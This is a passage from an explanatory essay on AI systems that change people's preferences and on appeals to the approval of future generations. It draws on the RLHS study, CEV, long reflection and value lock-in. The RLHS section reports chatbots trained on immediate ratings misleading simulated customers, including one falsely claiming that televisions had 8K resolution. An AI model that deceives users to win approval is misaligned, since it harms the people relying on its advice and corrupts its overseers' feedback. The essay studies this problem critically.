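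There may also be no safe length in between. In one of their constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The totals cross twice:

| Planning horizon | Inaction | Influence | Better for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence |
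| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

Engineers who shortened this program's horizon from 16 steps to 10 to make it safer would create the incentive they wanted to remove.

It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a program plans. Suppose a video service appears to plan only one step ahead because it picks one video at a time, choosing the one after which it predicts the user will keep watching longest. Its engineers regularly retrain it on how long people actually watched, which depends on the videos it picked later. Carroll and colleagues show that if its predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining will lead it to make the same choices as a program that plans the whole session.

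### Ratings before and after the outcome

Researchers have tested a narrower version of the problem on real language models, the programs that write a chatbot's text. People who rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings therefore rewards chatbots for raising false hopes.

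The main test was a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. Buying nothing scores 0, and a purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1. A purchase that has the feature scores the price of the cheapest product with that feature, divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and she pays $1,000 for another one, the purchase scores 0.8.

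Liang and colleagues trained small models from Meta's Llama family and used a larger Llama model to simulate the customers. When the larger model rated each conversation immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training, but the true score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

The paper is named after its alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which a model first simulates what the customer would buy and whether it would suit her, and the judge sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't influence them by what it tells the customer, so it gains nothing from false promises. With this training, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

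Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two differently trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
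|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so the ratings did not reveal the difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done.

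The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies had been prepared in advance, and people gave their second rating soon after the first. The experiment can't show how people would feel after living with a real purchase for a year. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating again, so their second ratings would not reveal whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

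Hindsight helps these customers because they want the same television before and after. Liang and colleagues' model holds preferences fixed, so the customer resembles the shopper with the fluoride toothpaste. Hindsight would not protect Bob, whose preferences change. If engineers simulated his future and asked Bob the believer to rate it, they would be using the final objective, and the training would reward converting him in one step. If they showed the simulated future to present-day Bob instead, he would object. But then they would be using something like the initial objective, and if Bob had started as a believer, he would remain one.

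### Answers that change without any influence

To tell whether a program is changing people's judgements, researchers need to know how much those judgements would change without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and the facts shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

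The 404 people who validly completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when the considerations on each side were more evenly matched. These figures describe the more persistent participants, because they exclude another 823 people who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

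Random variation in a person's answers can look like a change of mind. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time and the opposite answer, at random, the rest of the time. If researchers ask her twice, she will contradict herself with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though her view hasn't changed. So if engineers find that 18 per cent of users changed their answers after talking to a chatbot, they can't conclude that the chatbot persuaded them. They would need to compare everyone who talked to the chatbot with similar people who never did.

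Some of the variation was systematic. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which might mean they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired of the task. A program trained on everyone's latest answers would follow both changes that come from reflection and changes that come from fatigue. Keswani and colleagues want training to follow the former and ignore the latter, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a record of choices why a person changed.

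### Replacing approval as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that approval is the wrong target for programs that help people with many parts of their lives, because preferences vary too much with time and context. It proposes that such a program should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects negotiate and agree on. A standard might require a shopping chatbot to admit that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, regardless of how the customer will rate the answer. Another might require Alice's assistant to remind her once of what she asked for and then order the fast food.

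A program can't meet such standards merely by pleasing its user. The standards don't remove disagreement, since people who differ over whether the program should nudge Diana will also differ over what a good assistant would do. The people who agree on the standards may also have spent years using AI systems that shaped their opinions. But they can argue about a rule in public before it applies to anyone, whereas a user may never notice what her ratings have taught a chatbot.

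Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead propose that engineers try to control how people's preferences change. They distinguish between immediate wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and general values. For example, a program could satisfy Alice's want for fast food while weakening her commitment to her health. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave people more able to act for themselves.

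The reflection condition would not help Bob much, because as a believer he might reflect at length and endorse what had happened to him. The information and manipulation conditions would have to protect him, and engineers would need a way to measure whether a program met them. Asking users more often would not be a neutral way to measure this. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the wording of the question affects which preference they form.

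The incentive to change people may also grow when a program serves many of them at once. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, point out that a group whose members want similar things may be easier to satisfy, which could reward a program for making them more alike. They also describe an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes, and suggest judging it by whether each friend gets a fair share of dinners they like over time. If each friend likes a different cuisine, each booking pleases only one of them. An assistant that could get all five to prefer pizza would please everyone every time and also score perfectly on fairness.

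## Appealing to the approval of future generations

Campaigners for an unpopular cause often appeal to the approval of people who don't exist yet. They say that history will vindicate them, or that their opponents' grandchildren will be ashamed. Piano teachers and psychiatrists also appeal to future approval, but they expect it from the person they are overruling. If Ana moves abroad, she will still remember why she wanted to stay. But people who grow up in 2100 will never have held our preferences, and they will have learned their values in a society that our choices helped to shape.

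### Moral futurism

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked one version of this appeal in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it *moral futurism*, the view that whichever morality will prevail is right because it will prevail. He found it in Karl Marx, who thought history had to pass through certain stages on its way to socialism and treated the morality of the working class as the morality of the future. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Popper regarded this as another form of the moral positivism he attributed to Hegel, the doctrine that a society's existing standards are right. On Popper's reading, Marx sided with the people who will hold power later, rather than with those who hold it now, as Hegel did.

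Predicting that a morality will win doesn't show that it deserves to. Suppose a man in 1940 was convinced that Nazi Germany would win the war, and that a century later all Europeans would have grown up admiring it. Moral futurism implies that he should have started admiring it too. If he had changed his forecast in 1943, moral futurism would have required him to change his morality as well.

Lütge explains in *Popper's Ethics* that Popper thought norms cannot be logically derived from facts. This includes facts about the future. But Lütge adds that Popper believed in moral progress through experience, and thought people can criticise norms by looking at their consequences. Later generations will have seen more of the consequences of what we do, so we may be able to learn from them even if their opinions don't make anything right.

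### Appiah's warning signs

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah made a more modest use of future opinion in a *Washington Post* essay of 2010, which asked what future generations will condemn us for. Crisis Magazine's *What's headed to history's dustbin* and the blog post *Here today, condemned tomorrow* report his three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation:

1. People have already heard the arguments against it. The case against slavery, for example, had been around for centuries before abolition.
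2. Its defenders tend not to answer with moral arguments. They appeal to things like cost or necessity.
3. Its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face the evils they are complicit in. People who ate sugar and wore cotton didn't think about the slaves who had produced them, so abolitionists published detailed drawings of slave ships.

Appiah found all three signs in the American prison system, in a passage that the website Afflictor reprints. Everyone knew that prisons wasted lives, officials defended them by citing costs and administrative difficulties, and the public preferred not to know the details. At the time, the United States had 4 per cent of the world's population and 25 per cent of its prisoners. His other candidates for future condemnation included factory farming.

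The signs would still matter if Appiah's forecast turned out to be wrong. Even if factory farming lasted forever and our descendants approved of it, its defenders today would still be avoiding the moral arguments and the details. The prediction mainly prompts readers to notice weaknesses they could have found without it.

The signs can also miss serious wrongs. Some defenders of slavery made moral arguments for it, including the American senator John C. Calhoun, who called it "a positive good" in 1837. The first sign also requires people to have already heard the objections, so it can't reveal a wrong that nobody has noticed.

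### Karnofsky's future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted a method that could find such wrongs. Karnofsky (2022), in *Future-proof ethics*, looks for ways to make decisions that will look better, after a great deal of moral progress, than the decisions people reach by following intuitions they have picked up from those around them. He proposes three principles:

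- *Systemization.* Derive moral judgements from a few carefully examined principles instead of judging each case by intuition, which convenience and convention can distort.
- *Thin utilitarianism.* Use consistent weights to compare benefits and harms, and accept that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm.
- *Sentientism.* Count the interests of any being that can feel pleasure or suffer, including animals and perhaps some machines.

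Together, these principles suggest that reducing the suffering of billions of farm animals could matter more than many causes with more emotional appeal. They also have implications that future generations might reject. Suppose a worker is being electrocuted, and rescuing him would interrupt a broadcast. If his agony counts for a million units and the interruption would take one unit from each viewer, thin utilitarianism favours leaving him there once the audience passes a million. Karnofsky says he finds some of the implications uncomfortable. He compromises with more conventional ethics and keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

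He cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as evidence for the method. Bentham called for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts well before most people accepted them. But a reader commenting on *Future-proof ethics* names another utilitarian, the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights. Bentham and Mill may be famous partly because their opinions later became widely accepted. To find out whether utilitarianism helps people anticipate later moral views, we would have to look at the forgotten utilitarians too.

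### Progress or drift

Critics of Karnofsky's post also asked why anyone should care what future people think. They argued that each generation judges earlier ones by its own standards, and that the changes in those standards could be random. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replied that he never meant to endorse whatever comes next. He uses "progress" to mean changes that the reader would count as improvements, for instance because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality is one.

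This reply separates him from the moral futurists, but the opinions of future generations are then no longer the standard, so somebody has to decide which of their changes are improvements. A man from 1400 could apply the same definition and conclude that Europe has declined morally since his time.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, offers a simple model of the disagreement. A society's values are scored on 26 scales from −1 to 1. One society might score 0.8 on racial equality, while another, which thinks people should favour their own race, scores −0.3. According to the *random walk theory*, these scores change at random. According to the *arc of history theory*, they tend to move towards the correct values, slowly and with setbacks.

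If the random walk theory is true, and each score moves up or down by 0.1 every century with equal probability, some of these moves cancel out. The typical gap between today's score and the score n centuries ago is therefore 0.1 × √n (the square root of the average squared gap, ignoring the ends of the scale).

| Centuries ago | Typical gap from today's score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
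| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 |

A historian in this society would probably see her ancestors moving steadily toward her own values, but historians in every other century would tend to see the same pattern, whichever way the scores had moved. Each generation approves of the changes that gave it its values, so its approval is as likely after drift as after progress. This is another case of induced approval, and it is no more informative than the 10 Ana gives any town after her employer drugs her.

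### Evidence that could tell them apart

Schwitzgebel suggests looking for values that societies move toward from different starting points. If the correct score for racial equality is 0.8, societies near 0.8 should tend to stay there, and one that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and then 0.2. If values change at random, societies should not tend to stay at any particular score, and no trend should last or appear across many cultures. Testing this would require a survey of moral values in many cultures over centuries or millennia, which Schwitzgebel admits would be difficult to do well.

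Such a survey could show that values tend to change in a particular direction, but that direction might still be wrong. Societies copy, trade with and conquer one another, so many of them may agree because one powerful society spread its values. Even isolated societies might converge on values that help them win wars or get rich. Convergence is better evidence of progress when societies reach the same view independently and the view gives them no such advantage.

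Changes of view are easier to interpret when they come from correcting a factual error. A magistrate who burned a woman for killing cattle by magic would have had no reason to burn her if he had learned that magic doesn't exist. Like the shopper who learns that fluoride works, he could have recognised this by applying his own values to better information. Later generations may also know how a policy turned out, which its supporters could only guess.

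The correction of factual mistakes can explain why moral concern has sometimes narrowed, contrary to the usual story of progress in which it extends to more and more beings. Commenters on *Future-proof ethics* point out that most people no longer worry about the interests of ghosts, ancestors or sacred animals. Anyone who stops believing in ghosts has a good reason to stop weighing their interests. The explanation works less well for ancestors, because someone can respect a dead grandmother's wishes without thinking that she is watching.

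The people a practice harmed can provide evidence too. Enslaved people condemned slavery while it was legal, so we don't have to rely on the opinions of generations who grew up after abolition. Their testimony is especially useful because their society put them under great pressure to accept slavery.

These kinds of evidence may not settle disagreements that are only about values. One commenter imagines a future in which artificial wombs have made babies plentiful. Parents raise several babies to the age of three months, keep the one whose personality and sleeping habits they like best, and painlessly kill the others. These parents might know every fact we know, and the babies are too young to object. If society after society adopted this custom, many of us would distrust convergence before we approved of the custom.

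### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the first goal given to a superintelligent AI should be to follow what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than what people's actual descendants would want, since they might be misinformed or indoctrinated. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

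For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where the results agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky describes three things that make such a prediction less trustworthy:

- *Spread*: a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on decisions she hasn't made.
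- *Muddle*: her wishes conflict, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. The woman who would regret both marrying and staying single has the same problem.
- *Distance*: the wishes would be hard to explain to her as she is now, or even incomprehensible.

A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote. The AI should also be quicker to accept a warning than an instruction. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where humanity's future depends on choices it hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the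 options open.

Yudkowsky warns people against using this method on one another. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, a politician shouldn't claim to know what Fred really wants. The proposal was provisional, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The wiki lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

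In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, and then spend a long time considering what future to aim for before it does anything irreversible. Real people would do the thinking in this *long reflection*, so it needs no model of what billions of people would think. But it might last for generations, and each new generation would grow up with values that the reflection had already influenced.

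### Which reflection?

Both proposals depend on knowing what counts as good reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He doubts that there is one correct way to idealise someone. If the idealised person's attitudes determine what is valuable, we can't choose an idealisation by checking which one leads to the true values.

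Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why, except to say that it's a bit like happiness, and he thinks it probably isn't conscious. He says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone mad. The same doubt arose about a perfect adviser to one person, but an adviser to humanity could impose the mistake on everyone.

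In a more ordinary example, a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. If so, she should be an egoist, and after reading it she would agree. If not, she can call the book a kind of brainwashing. Carlsmith considers the rule that we should distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a pattern of dots that could convince people of anything. But this rule would also count against people's attachment to their hometown, since they would have grown attached to whichever town they grew up in. It also doesn't exclude the novel, which works because of what it says.

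The order in which somebody hears the same arguments might also affect their conclusion, though not if each argument has a fixed weight. Suppose a woman begins with even odds on whether she should give away much of her income. An argument for giving multiplies the odds by 4 and the novel halves them, so she ends at 2 to 1 in favour whichever comes first. But suppose instead that whichever comes first makes her dismiss the other. If she starts with the novel, she finds the argument sentimental and ends at 2 to 1 against. If she starts with the argument, she sees the novel as an excuse for selfishness and ends at 4 to 1 in favour. She would approve of every step on either path, just as Ben approved of every move in his circle of towns.

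People who expect reflection to converge can reply that human minds are very alike, and that the most serious disagreements often involve false beliefs, which reflection should remove. Their view doesn't require agreement about everything. People who have thought for a thousand years may still disagree about ice cream, but this matters far less than whether they agree about slavery, because each of them can choose their own flavour.

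The reply may be right, but nobody has tried reflection on close to this scale. The reply would gain support if groups with different starting values, using different methods and studying the same evidence in different orders, kept reaching the same answers. The methods need to differ because a shared method could produce the agreement by itself. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to think that doing so is the highest good. If every group used the machine as part of its reflection, they would all agree, but their agreement would show only how the machine affects people.

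Carlsmith concludes that it is up to people, not their hypothetical selves, to decide how much authority those selves have. He allows that certain strong empirical assumptions would weaken his case. For example, if every reasonable method of reflection led to the same values, it would matter much less which one we chose.

### Values that stay on the first path

Long reflection would come too late if a society had already fixed its values. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events within our lifetimes could have this effect. The title refers to effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how good we should expect that future to be. He thinks this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ)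 by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

History has never stopped changing, but MacAskill thinks it could. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Rulers have always died, failed to control what their successors valued, and lost power to rivals or new inventions. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, could remove these limits. A government could build AGI systems to enforce a constitution and store copies of the originals to check later systems for changes in their goals. Leaders who could live indefinitely, or copy their minds, would not have to hand over power.

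They wouldn't need to start with permanent control either. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought gives older examples of rulers who tried to eliminate rival values. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, so nobody was left to judge the crusade from a Cathar's point of view.

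A future government might not need violence. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. The citizens of a dictatorship could then support their leader sincerely because somebody had designed them to. A survey would find universal approval however badly the government ruled.

People with good intentions could also lock in a society's values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes their place. MacAskill thinks that moral progress may depend partly on the same process, because children don't simply inherit their parents' views. If parents could choose their children's values, most would probably choose values like their own, and this source of change would weaken even in a democracy.

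MacAskill's argument depends on forecasts about technologies that don't exist yet, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur. Even a perfectly obedient AI might not save a government from splits among its leaders. But past instability is only weak evidence against his argument, because the rulers who failed to make their values last had none of these technologies.

### A future that is good on its own terms

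Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that if humanity is to survive very powerful AI, a small group of people will have to step in to prevent a catastrophe. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he argues that this group should end the danger and then leave the larger decisions about the future to a process that allows moral growth, rather than make them itself. He thinks people are much more likely to fail to control the AI and destroy themselves, but if they succeed, he is fairly hopeful that they will find a good process. He wants the future to be "great on its own terms". He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals permanently two thousand years ago, and says it would be a tragedy for any single modern society to do the same.

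If a future is great on its own terms whenever the people who live in it approve of it, then a Rome that lasted forever would qualify, as long as its citizens grew up admiring slavery. So would a dictatorship whose citizens were designed to approve of it. Soares clearly means to exclude both, so his standard must depend on how people got their values and whether they could still change their minds. Anyone who chooses a process for handing over the future must also decide which changes count as growth, and that decision will reflect their own values.

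Some processes still restrict later generations less than others. A constitution that people can criticise and amend gives them a chance to correct its authors, which they would not have if an AI enforced the original text forever.

However, leaving the future free also leaves torture possible, as a reader commenting on Soares's essay points out. The reader finds it very hard to weigh that freedom against the possibility of torture. Most people would probably accept a permanent ban on torture, even though it would bind their descendants. But somebody would need the power to enforce the ban everywhere and indefinitely. Forethought also warns that a world that begins by fixing a few minimal norms could end up fixing far more.
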